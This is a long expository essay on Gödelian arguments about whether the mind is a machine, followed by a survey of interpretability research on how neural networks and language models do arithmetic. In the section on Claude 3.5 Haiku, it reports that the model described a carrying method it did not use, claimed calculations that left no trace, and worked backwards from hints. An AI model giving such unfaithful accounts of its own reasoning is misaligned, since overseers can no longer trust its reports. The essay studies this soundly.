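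In April 2026, a reader pointed out a gap in Schwarz's argument. Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 can also believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent, without believing the long formal sentence the argument is about. Schwarz conceded the gap but still suspects there is a real paradox. His result limits which formal sentences a person can consistently accept, but ordinary confidence in one's own consistency may not amount to accepting one of them.

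### Truth about truth

In step 3 of his argument, Penrose claims that everything F′ proves is true. F′ proves "Anna is F", so "true" has to apply to statements about what Anna can prove. Anna must also know that whatever she can prove is true. This is a statement about truth, and if she can prove it, it applies to itself. The argument therefore seems to need a notion of truth that covers statements about truth. EAT excludes such a notion to avoid paradox.

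Stern shows that the assumptions the argument needs about truth are inconsistent with one another. Three of them are enough for a contradiction:

- If a statement holds, then it is true that it holds.
- If "if P, then Q" is true and P is true, then Q is true.
- For statements of arithmetic, being true is the same as holding, so "0 = 1" is true only if 0 = 1.

Let L be a sentence that holds exactly when L is not true. If L were not true, L would hold, and by the first assumption it would then be true. So L is true, which means L does not hold. Then "not L" holds, and by the first assumption it is also true. Since "if L, then if not L, then 0 = 1" is a truth of logic, applying the second assumption twice makes "0 = 1" true, and by the third assumption 0 = 1. Stern also tried limiting the assumptions to statements that do not contain the word "true", but a sentence about what Anna can prove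 led to a similar contradiction.

Stewart Shapiro had given much the same diagnosis in 2003. He found that the premises are inconsistent if the notions of truth and provability are unrestricted, and that the usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or require assumptions a mechanist can reject. Per Lindström, who discussed the argument in 2001 and 2006, said that people commonly agreed it was inconclusive but were less clear about why.

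Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, studied the argument in DTK, a system in which statements about truth can themselves be true without contradiction. DTK extends a theory of truth that Feferman published in 2008. It has a predicate for "determinate", which separates sentences that are true or false from paradoxical ones like L. All arithmetical sentences are determinate. In DTK, one can always infer a statement from the claim that it is true, but the reverse inference requires the statement to be determinate. Similarly, before concluding from a derivation of a statement that Anna can prove it, one must also derive that the statement is determinate.

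These restrictions block Penrose's argument. According to *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (Corradini and Galvan, 2022), Koellner objected to one step that introduces truth and one that introduces provability, because each applies its rule to an indeterminate statement. In the list above, these are step 3, which treats "Anna is F" as true, and step 5, which treats "if Anna is F, then G(F′)" as something she can prove.

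DTK proves Gödel's disjunction. But Koellner proved that, if everything DTK proves about arithmetic is true, it can neither prove nor refute either half, so it does not settle whether some machine matches the mind or whether there are absolutely undecidable truths. Adding stronger principles about absolute provability does not change this. Koellner also gave reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help, though he could not prove this, because nobody can survey every possible theory of truth.

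The philosophers Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan have tried to save part of the argument. In 2022 they reinterpreted Koellner's two disputed steps to concern only arithmetical statements, which made the steps legitimate but left the argument partly inconclusive. In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), they observed that DTK proves that no formal system matches Anna on every statement in DTK's own language. But this conclusion is indeterminate, so DTK cannot establish that it is true.

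They also derived a result that avoids this problem. If some F matches Anna on all arithmetical statements, she can prove a determinate statement outside arithmetic that F does not prove. Any such statement must mention truth, determinateness or absolute provability, since DTK's language has no other vocabulary beyond arithmetic. The result therefore doesn't affect the mechanist thesis, which is about the mathematical statements a mind can prove.

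Corradini and Galvan allow that a machine might surpass people in arithmetic, but claim that people cannot know that F is consistent if F proves an arithmetical statement that people cannot prove. Their proof wrongly assumes that a consistent system proves only arithmetical truths. PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is consistent, and people can know this if they know that PA is consistent. Yet this system proves a false statement, which people who prove only truths could not prove. The claim is correct for P-sentences. If a computation stops, PA can prove that it does by listing its steps, so a consistent system that contains PA never proves that the computation runs for ever.

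Gödel had hoped that a solution to the paradoxes would yield a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Stern found that some consistent theories of truth do yield such a proof. In these theories, "L or not L" is a truth of logic but does not count as true, because neither "L" nor "not L" counts as true. If Anna is F, and F includes ordinary logic, then she can prove "L or not L". But whatever she can prove is true, so "L or not L" would be both true and not true.

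Stern finds this proof unconvincing because it exploits a peculiarity of the theories, which prove some statements that are untrue by the theories' own standards. The proof also never uses the fact that a program can list the theorems of F, so it would equally rule out a non-mechanical mind that accepts ordinary logic.

### From logic to physics

Penrose wanted a scientific account of the mind, so he took his arguments to be about the physical world. If mathematicians do something that no computer could simulate, and they do it with their brains, then some physical process is not computable. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a person produces only a finite amount of behaviour in a lifetime and some program could reproduce all of it, so no observation could show that a mathematician is not computational. Penrose answered that astronomers have only finitely many observations of the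 planets, yet still infer laws from them. He added that a program with stored answers to every possible question would need exponentially more memory than a person, and that somebody with understanding would have to supply the answers. These are good reasons to think that mathematicians do not look up stored answers, but they do not rule out programs that work the answers out.

Penrose expected the non-computable process to belong to an undiscovered theory that would unite quantum physics with the classical physics of everyday objects. He proposed that this process acts in the brain through quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes that form part of the internal skeleton of neurons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics. He accepted that no single experiment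 could show directly that nature is non-computable. Physicists would have to test the new theory in other ways and then accept its implications, as they did with the determinism of Newton's theory. Chalmers replied that it is no easier to see why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness than why computation should. McDermott thought the proposal had no plausibility apart from the Gödelian argument, although Penrose said he had other motivations for it. Penrose defended the Gödelian argument again in a 2006 address for the Gödel centenary, which he published in 2011.

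## 1998 to 2026: How far the imagined mathematician differs from real ones

Because real people prove only finitely many theorems, Gödel, Lucas and Penrose argued about an idealised mathematician, and most of their critics accepted the idealisation. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner compares joining the debate to entering Kafka's castle, since one accepts an implausible scenario and then reasons carefully from there. He doubts that the debate is framed in sensible terms. Even if the idealised mathematician surpassed every machine, someone would still have to explain what that has to do with real people.

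### What the idealisation adds

One defence of imagining such a mathematician is that scientists often idealise. Physicists calculate how a ball would roll without friction, and Turing gave his machines an endless tape. These idealisations work because known laws or rules determine what would happen without the limit. The rules of long multiplication likewise determine what a tireless and careful person would get by multiplying million-digit numbers. But Gödelian arguments need a mathematician who keeps finding new axioms and methods, and nobody knows what a person would find in a million years. If a program could work that out, the mechanist would be right. The idealisation is therefore clearest for people following rules, where mechanists and their opponents already agree.

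*Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory* (Wrigley, 2019) describes the idealised mathematician in the usual way, as having as much material, time and brain-power as needed, though always a finite amount. "Brain-power" is doubtful because it could include a greater ability to grasp difficult concepts, which might change a mathematician's methods, whereas extra memory would not.

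The logician Arnon Avron doubts that the idea of a real person with the limits removed is definite. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, suggests that an immortal Archimedes, working alone, might never have discovered Gödel's theorems, because his culture did not even have the number zero. Gödel could prove different things at four, twenty-five and seventy, so "the mind of Gödel" has to mean his mind at a certain time. Avron finds Stewart Shapiro's criticisms from 1998 and 2016 especially convincing. Avron says Shapiro showed that no version of the mechanist thesis is precise enough for Gödel's theorems to undermine it.

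It is also unclear whose mind the argument is about. The philosopher Timothy Williamson wrote in 2016 that Gödel's talk of "the human mind" was "dangerously misleading". He thought the phrase might work better if all normal people had the same competence and differed only through accidental limits on their performance. Avron points out that mathematicians disagree about which axioms are true. If one of them, W, can see that a strong axiom of infinity is true and Penrose cannot, W can infer that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are consistent with this axiom. This consistency claim is an arithmetical statement of the kind Lucas and Penrose rely on, and Penrose has no apparent way to know it. By Penrose's own reasoning, W's mind would then surpass his.

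Gödel told Wang that he meant an individual mind with an unlimited life span, not the collective mind of the species. The collective reading would not help much, because a group can lack limits that each of its members has. In an example from Avron, a machine counts as a "mathematician" if it prints only arithmetical truths, and a statement counts as agreed once 1,000 such machines have printed it. Every arithmetical truth is then agreed, though no one machine prints them all. The example needs infinitely many machines, but a humanity that never died out would also contain infinitely many mathematicians.

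### Adding consistency for ever

Wrigley argues that anyone who thinks the mind surpasses every machine should be able to sketch how. Lucas's contest suggests a method. Stage 0 is Peano arithmetic, each later finite stage adds the statement that the previous stage is consistent, and stage ω combines all the finite stages.

To state in arithmetic that stage ω is consistent, one must use a program that lists the stage's axioms. Many programs list the same axioms, and PA may be unable to prove that they do. Consistency statements about the same axioms can therefore differ in strength if they use different programs.

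Turing used this in his 1939 paper on "ordinal logics". He considered true statements of the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, which say that every number has some checkable property. He showed that stage ω + 1 can prove any such statement if one chooses the right description of stage ω. His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, then unproved, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

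A simplified version of his trick uses a program that lists the axioms of stage ω. Before listing each axiom, the program tests another possible counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and if it finds a real one, it adds "0 = 1" as an axiom. The theorem is true, so the program lists exactly the axioms of stage ω. The trick then adds the statement that the listed system is consistent. PA can prove that a counterexample would make the system inconsistent, so Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the added statement in a few lines.

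But nobody is justified in adopting the new axiom without knowing that the program never lists "0 = 1", which amounts to knowing Fermat's Last Theorem. Turing noticed this and wrote that such a proof would really assume the theorem in the choice of description. Mathematicians now know that the program never lists "0 = 1", but only because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem by other means in the 1990s. Shapiro concluded that one might as well add the desired statement to PA as an axiom. The resulting proof is sound if the statement is true and worthless otherwise.

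In 1962 Feferman replaced consistency with a stronger principle. At each step, he added the assumption that if the current system proves for each number separately that it has some property, then every number has that property. He showed that every arithmetical truth, however complex, then appears at some stage. But his proof also depends on specially chosen descriptions of the stages. Feferman and Clifford Spector found ways of describing the stages that cover every stage a program can describe but leave unproved some truths of the simple form Turing considered.

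### Recognising a stage

Logicians name the stages with numbers. In Kleene's scheme, 0 names stage 0, and if n names a stage then 2ⁿ names the next, so the names begin 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. A stage like ω, with no stage immediately before it, has names of the form 3 × 5ᵉ, where program number e lists names of stages leading up to it. To know that such a number is a name, one must know that program e never stops producing numbers and that they are all names, in the right order. No program can list all the names and nothing else.

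Lucas replied in 1996 that he needs only the next name after the one the mechanist gives him, and anyone can find it by calculating a power of two. Wrigley answers that Lucas must first verify that the mechanist's number is a name. Otherwise, Lucas has no reason to think the next system proves only truths.

If a mathematician moves to a new stage only after proving, at an earlier one, that the new stage's number is a name, a program can follow the same procedure and list everything it proves. The incompleteness theorems therefore apply to the whole list. To get beyond every machine this way, the mathematician has to recognise some names without such a proof, and nobody has explained how.

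Avron may be a real example of the cautious mathematician. He regards only "predicative" mathematics as absolutely certain, roughly meaning mathematics that does not define a set by referring to a collection that already contains it. In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently described formal systems that, they claimed, prove exactly the arithmetical statements a strict predicativist can be certain of. Feferman used an infinite series of systems. He thought a predicativist could accept each theorem of each system, but could not see that the series as a whole was acceptable. If Feferman was right, he knew which machine matched the mathematics Avron is certain of, and he knew a statement, equivalent to that machine's consistency, that Avron could not be certain of. Avron finds it hard to accept that he is equivalent to a machine while Lucas and Penrose are not. He could still adopt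 new principles, which would end the match.

Wrigley (2022), in *Gödel's Disjunctive Argument*, connects the problem of recognising stages to Gödel's optimism. Wrigley shows that no arithmetical statement is absolutely undecidable if and only if the idealised mathematician can pick out enough names that the corresponding systems, built with Feferman's principle, together prove every arithmetical truth. A mathematician with this ability could use the systems to prove any arithmetical truth. For the converse, Wrigley uses a program found by the logician Torkel Franzén, which turns any arithmetical statement into a number that is a name exactly when the statement is true. A mathematician who could settle every statement could use this program to find the names.

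The ability therefore cannot explain why people should be able to settle every arithmetical question, because saying that they have it amounts to saying that they can. Gödel thought that people do have a non-mechanical way of recognising such orderings, but he gave no argument for this in the remarks that Wrigley quotes. Wrigley sees no good reason to believe in the ability and concludes that there very probably are absolutely undecidable statements, but acknowledges that this is not a proof. A lack of evidence for an ability is weaker than evidence against it, though it counts for more here because the ability would be extraordinary.

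Gödel had objected that human reason would be "utterly irrational" if it asked questions it could not answer while insisting that only reason could answer them. Wrigley replies that nobody could knowingly be faced with such a question. The likely candidates are statements that the system at some stage is consistent. If the mathematician recognises the stage's name, they know the system is sound, and the next system proves the statement. Otherwise, they have no reason to think the statement is true. Absolutely undecidable truths could therefore exist without anyone ever being able to identify one.

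### Machines that take answers back

The idealised mathematician discussed so far never makes mistakes, but Turing thought that finding new methods might require making them. *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems* (Savelyev, 2022) studies machines that can correct their mistakes. These machines print arithmetical statements marked plus or minus. A plus means that the machine now accepts the statement, and a minus means that it does not. The machine's settled output is every statement that it marks plus at some point and never marks minus afterwards. Like Gold's language learner, the machine can settle on the right answer without detecting that it has done so.

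Such machines can do things that ordinary ones can't. For example, a program can keep searching for whole-number solutions to every equation with whole-number coefficients, such as x² + y² = 3, marking each equation plus until it finds a solution and minus from then on. The equations that stay marked plus are exactly those without solutions, and no ordinary program can list those. Another program settles on exactly the computations that never stop. Unlike Penrose's imagined infallible being, it also accepts some wrong ones at first, but it eventually withdraws each one.

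That makes it risky to draw conclusions about people from an idealised mathematician. If "idealised" means "given unlimited time to settle on an answer", then a person whose every mental step is computable can, once idealised, produce a set of statements that no program can list. The mechanist thesis would then be false of the idealised mathematician, even though nothing in anyone's brain was beyond a computer. Savelyev concludes that applying Gödel's disjunction to settled output requires stronger incompleteness theorems.

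He proves two results. The settled output F must include PA and be 1-consistent. This means that F is consistent and does not prove that a number with some checkable property exists while refuting every candidate, as PA plus the negation of Con(PA) does. From the machine's program, one can then construct a true statement that F does not prove. PA, and therefore F, proves that this statement is true if F is 1-consistent, so F, like ordinary systems, cannot prove the premise it would need, which is its own 1-consistency.

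Consistency alone would not be enough. Some self-correcting machines settle every arithmetical statement one way or the other without contradiction, but they must get some wrong, because no machine of this kind can settle on exactly the truths of arithmetic. So Turing was right that a machine can escape the original theorems by making mistakes, but if it eventually corrects them all, a similar limit applies to the answers it settles on. McDermott's argument covered only communities that correct their mistakes by a known deadline, while Savelyev's theorems do not need a deadline.

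Savelyev applies the result to humanity as a whole. He defines humanity's settled output as the arithmetic that a majority comes to accept and never abandons, and assumes that if the physical processes behind this output are computable, then some self-correcting machine has the same settled output. So if humanity's settled arithmetic includes PA and is 1-consistent, either something in the brain is not computable or humanity will never establish some arithmetical truth. Savelyev finds it inconceivable that the settled arithmetic is not 1-consistent, because human knowledge seems to converge on the truth. Such convergence is plausible for elementary arithmetic, but the theorem requires it for everything that people agree on for ever, including the consequences of axioms that nobody has thought of yet.

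### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Penrose assumed that mathematicians could know their own methods to be sound. A result from 2025 puts a similar assumption on the people who use a machine. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider AI systems that may answer "don't know", and define three properties:

- A system is **accurate** if every answer it gives is correct.
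- A group of people **trusts** a system if all of them assume that it is accurate.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In the simplest case, a system A has to say whether a program always stops. A always replies, and gives the same reply to the same question. As in Turing's example from 1950, someone writes a program that does the opposite of what A predicts: it runs for ever if A replies that it always stops, and otherwise stops immediately. An accurate A therefore never gives that reply, so the program always stops. People who trust A can prove this by the same reasoning, but A can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that behave randomly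 or might never reply, by having the program check a record of one of A's runs instead of running A. They also prove a version for systems that answer with probabilities.

Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from all AI, as Lucas and Penrose did, and the role of trust shows why their result does not. The human proof depends on the assumption that A is accurate. If that assumption is wrong, the program might run for ever. A could go through the same proof without announcing the result, so it does not fail for lack of insight. It cannot give the correct answer because doing so would make the program run for ever. One could also write a program that does the opposite of whatever a careful human referee predicts. The referee could not then predict correctly, while A could answer without affecting the outcome. By the paper's definitions, an accurate and trusted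 person would not be capable of human-level reasoning either.

### A system that checks its own proofs

All these results seem to leave a formal system unable to prove its own consistency. In November 2026 the logician Sergei Artemov argued in *Provability of Consistency* that this limit comes from the way logicians express consistency. He replaces the single statement Con(PA) with an endless series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of "0 = 1", 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. He calls a proof of such a series a "selector proof". It consists of a program that produces a separate proof for each statement and a proof that the program always succeeds.

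Stage ω is the easiest example. Any proof at stage ω has finitely many steps, so it uses only the axioms of some finite stage n. The consistency of stage n is an axiom of stage ω, so the proof cannot end in "0 = 1". A program can carry out this reasoning for any proof it receives, and stage ω can prove that the program always succeeds. Yet stage ω cannot prove the single statement that it is consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem.

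PA has no consistency axioms, so Artemov uses truth instead. Arithmetic can define truth for statements up to any fixed level of complexity, though Tarski showed that it cannot define truth for all its own statements. Given a proof in PA, Artemov's program chooses a definition of truth that covers the proof's most complex line. It then shows that the axioms in the proof are true and that each step preserves truth, so every line is true. Since "0 = 1" is false, it cannot be the last line. PA can prove that the program always succeeds, but it cannot prove Con(PA), because no single definition of truth covers every proof.

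Artemov holds that Con(PA) goes beyond what consistency requires. PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain extra "numbers" besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, an extra number satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it corresponds to no actual proof. PA cannot prove Con(PA) because it cannot exclude these structures. But a mathematician who asserts Con(PA) is talking about the ordinary numbers, and Con(PA) is true of them exactly when PA is consistent. The formula for Fermat's Last Theorem also covers the extra numbers in such structures, but mathematicians don't usually conclude that it goes beyond what Fermat claimed.

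A selector proof is also not reassuring by itself. Artemov describes a much cruder program that first checks whether a number codes a proof of "0 = 1". If not, it writes out the calculation. If so, it uses the contradiction to prove that the number does not code one. PA can also prove that this program always succeeds, but nobody would take that as evidence that PA is consistent. Artemov excludes such programs by requiring the selector proof to come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency. He points out that logicians already make a similar judgement when they reject Rosser's artificial version of "consistent". That comparison is fair, but the requirement means the formal proof persuades only people who also accept the informal argument behind it.

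Artemov says his result undercuts the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. It does weaken the claim that a machine can prove nothing about its own consistency, since PA can prove that any particular PA proof does not end in a contradiction. But selector proofs add no theorems to PA, so PA still cannot prove Con(PA) or its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas needed only one such statement. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently pointed out to Artemov in 2019 that PA also cannot give a selector proof of the consistency of stage 1. Putnam's objection that Lucas may not know the machine is consistent remains the stronger reply.

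## From 2023: Neural networks whose arithmetic can be inspected

Psychologists have to infer how people add from response times, errors and brain scans, but researchers can look inside an artificial neural network. A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, which multiply, add and apply simple rules such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the multipliers a little at a time until the answers are right, so nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. But anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it, so researchers can directly test how much a system's answers reveal about its process.

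Researchers usually begin by running the network on many inputs and recording the activity of its units. They look for patterns, such as a unit that is active whenever the answer ends in 5, and form a hypothesis about what the unit does. Then they change the unit's activity and run the network again. If the unit supplies the last digit of the answer, the change should alter that digit in a predictable way and leave the others alone. If nothing later in the network uses the unit, the change will make no difference. Jonas and Kording did something similar when they disabled a chip's transistors, but setting a unit to a chosen value allows more exact predictions than switching it off.

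### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. This means giving the remainder after dividing the total by 113, so 100 + 20 is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

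By then the network was placing numbers around a circle and adding them by rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0.5 and −0.866 for 300 degrees, and 0 and 1 for 90 degrees. Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

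- cos(300° + 90°) = (0.5 × 0) − (−0.866 × 1) = 0.866
- sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.866 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, so 10 + 3 is 1. To get its answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. Here the candidate 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

With 113 numbers spaced in order around one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's 1. The network instead uses five circles. Adding 1 moves a number 14 places round the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places round the others. On the first, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, one place short of a full turn. On the second, 8 × 35 is 280, which is two full turns and 54 places, so the same wrong answer lands almost opposite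 the right one and scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from all five circles, and the right answer has the highest total.

A formula built from the five circles accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies, performance improved slightly.

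They could also follow the mechanism as it formed. The network built it gradually while its answers to new sums were still poor, and those answers improved suddenly only later, as training removed the memorised ones. Someone who saw only the answers would have thought the network discovered the method all at once. On the training sums, they would have seen no change, because the network got those right early on from memory and later by rotation. The earlier and later stages of the network therefore had output equivalence on about 3,800 sums without process equivalence.

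### One procedure or two?

Different networks might also learn different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two designs to add modulo 59. One had the transformer's usual attention mechanism, which lets a network vary how much it draws on each part of its input. The other had fixed attention. Both learned to add perfectly. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the standard network used what they called the Clock, the rotation of numbers that Nanda and colleagues had described, and that the other used a procedure they called the Pizza.

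The Pizza procedure finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 0 and 1 each add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Pairs with a different sum have midpoints on a different line, so the network can determine the sum from the line. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

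A Pizza network should therefore give the correct answer a lower score when its two numbers are far apart on the circle, while a Clock network's score should not depend on that distance. If both networks always answer correctly, only the scores can reveal this difference, much as response times can separate two people who both add correctly. The two networks' scores did differ in this way. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one of its circles, its overall accuracy fell to 33%, and to zero for particular differences between the two numbers.

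The same network shows why intervention is more informative than observation. Its representations of numbers contained six circles. Three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three alone gave 16.7%. Someone who only observed the network's activity would have found all six and might have concluded that they mattered equally.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) question whether these are two different procedures. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both carry out a rough version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates. The circle with steps of 14 places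 favours numbers that differ from the right answer by small multiples of 8. The other circles favour other groups, and only the right answer belongs to all of them.

An overlapping team then re-examined the original evidence in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the Pizza's midpoint pattern in both, including the one identified as a Clock. They also compared hundreds of newly trained networks, in which the two designs were nearly indistinguishable. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues correctly described the circles and the final scoring, but not the step that combines the two numbers.

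Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested a design that receives the two numbers side by side. It kept a separate position for each number instead of merging them into a midpoint. They count this as the same algorithm, because discarding some of the information in the two positions yields the midpoint. Someone who compared the networks step by step might count two algorithms. Whether two processes count as the same depends on what one treats as a single step, as Pylyshyn pointed out about mental processes.

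The circles are common but not universal. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes them as a consistent finding across studies of modular addition, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network that learned to add uses similar periodic patterns and combines them by trigonometric identities. But only about a third of the single-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy met their strict test for circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of the procedures those networks used.

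### A language model does a sum

These networks only did addition, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Single units in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret. They traced how the features influenced one another as the model answered a question, then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing activity in the original model.

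The model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the rough size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit, going from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "ends in 5". Together they gave 95. The model had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do, but it did not carry the 1.

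The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal began around 1960, and volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Only the last digit changed, as expected, which is good evidence that the model was using the feature to add and not merely recalling a date.

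Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced how it had computed the sum in this conversation too, and found the same parallel paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to do sums through a separate effect of training. Unlike the children in Siegler's study, who described methods that fitted their response times, the model described a method that gives the right answer but was not the one it had used.

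The model's accounts of its own calculations are sometimes accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The model wrote out its steps, and the researchers found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to steps that would lead to it. The written steps looked plausible in all these cases, so a reader could not have told from them which ones the model had followed.

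Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes that capture only a small part of what the model does. The substitute also reproduces the model imperfectly. Their account of 36 + 59 is therefore probably incomplete, but the journal experiment would be hard to explain if the last-digit path did not exist.

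### Carrying from the left

Longer sums pose a different problem. A language model usually writes an answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so the model has to account for the carry into each digit before it has written the digits further right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 10,000 sums, each of three ten-digit numbers, to the model Qwen3-4B.

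In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11. Together they add 1.4 + 0.11, or 1.51, to the hundreds column, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal activity varied smoothly with this quantity, whereas the school method uses only the whole-number carries 0, 1 and 2. They propose that the model estimates the quantity with some noise and then rounds down. If the true value is 1.51, the estimate can be quite inaccurate and still give a carry of 1, but if the true value is 0.99, a tiny error can change the carry from 0 to 1. This explains why the model's mistakes were typically off by one in a digit, and why they clustered where the quantity was close to a whole number.

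When the model wrote a wrong digit, the correct one could often still be recovered from its activity. Wen and colleagues used this to build a check that compared two internal signals and corrected many of the errors. These are errors of conclusion in Turing's sense, although they look like slips.

They also make Turing's sample conversation harder to interpret. The wrong sum there is what someone would get by forgetting a carry, but a network that underestimated the carry could give the same answer. It would take many sums to tell the network from a person. The network should make mistakes mainly when the lower digits add up to just under or just over a round number, as in 57 + 42 or 57 + 44, whereas a forgetful person has no obvious reason to follow that pattern.

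Wen and colleagues studied the mechanism mainly in one model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

### Many explanations for one network

All these studies assume that careful inspection leads to the right explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether it leads to only one explanation. They used networks so small that a computer could list the possible explanations and check them against the field's usual standards. Their first example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This can be built from simpler operations in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether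 the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

One way to explain how a network gets its answers is to find a part of it, called a circuit, that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret the circuit's units. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Another way is to start with a candidate procedure and look for units that match its intermediate steps. Units match a step if changing them affects the answer exactly as changing the step would. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate procedures and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure, so changing the units did not settle which of the two the network was using.

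As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

These counts are high partly because the task was so simple. "Exclusive or" has only four possible combinations of inputs, which leaves few cases that could distinguish one explanation from another. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. But they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone of a larger network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

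Some of the surplus is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a part that contributes nothing to the output always gives another valid circuit. Accepting only the smallest circuit would exclude such cases, but finding it is computationally intractable in general. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity would be a sufficient criterion, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra unit.

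Several studies looked for the same problem in real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found a mild form of it in models with up to 1.4 billion adjustable numbers. Varying the inputs produced circuits that had different parts but did the same job, so researchers could disagree about where a computation happens and still agree about what it is. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of models and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

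Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets us do so reliably is enough. That is reasonable for engineers, but not enough for someone who wants to know whether two systems work the same way, because both might fit the same explanation and also fit different ones. Interventions rule out many explanations. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had simply remembered the year 1995, swapping the last-digit feature should not have produced 1998. But other explanations that nobody has tested may also fit the results.

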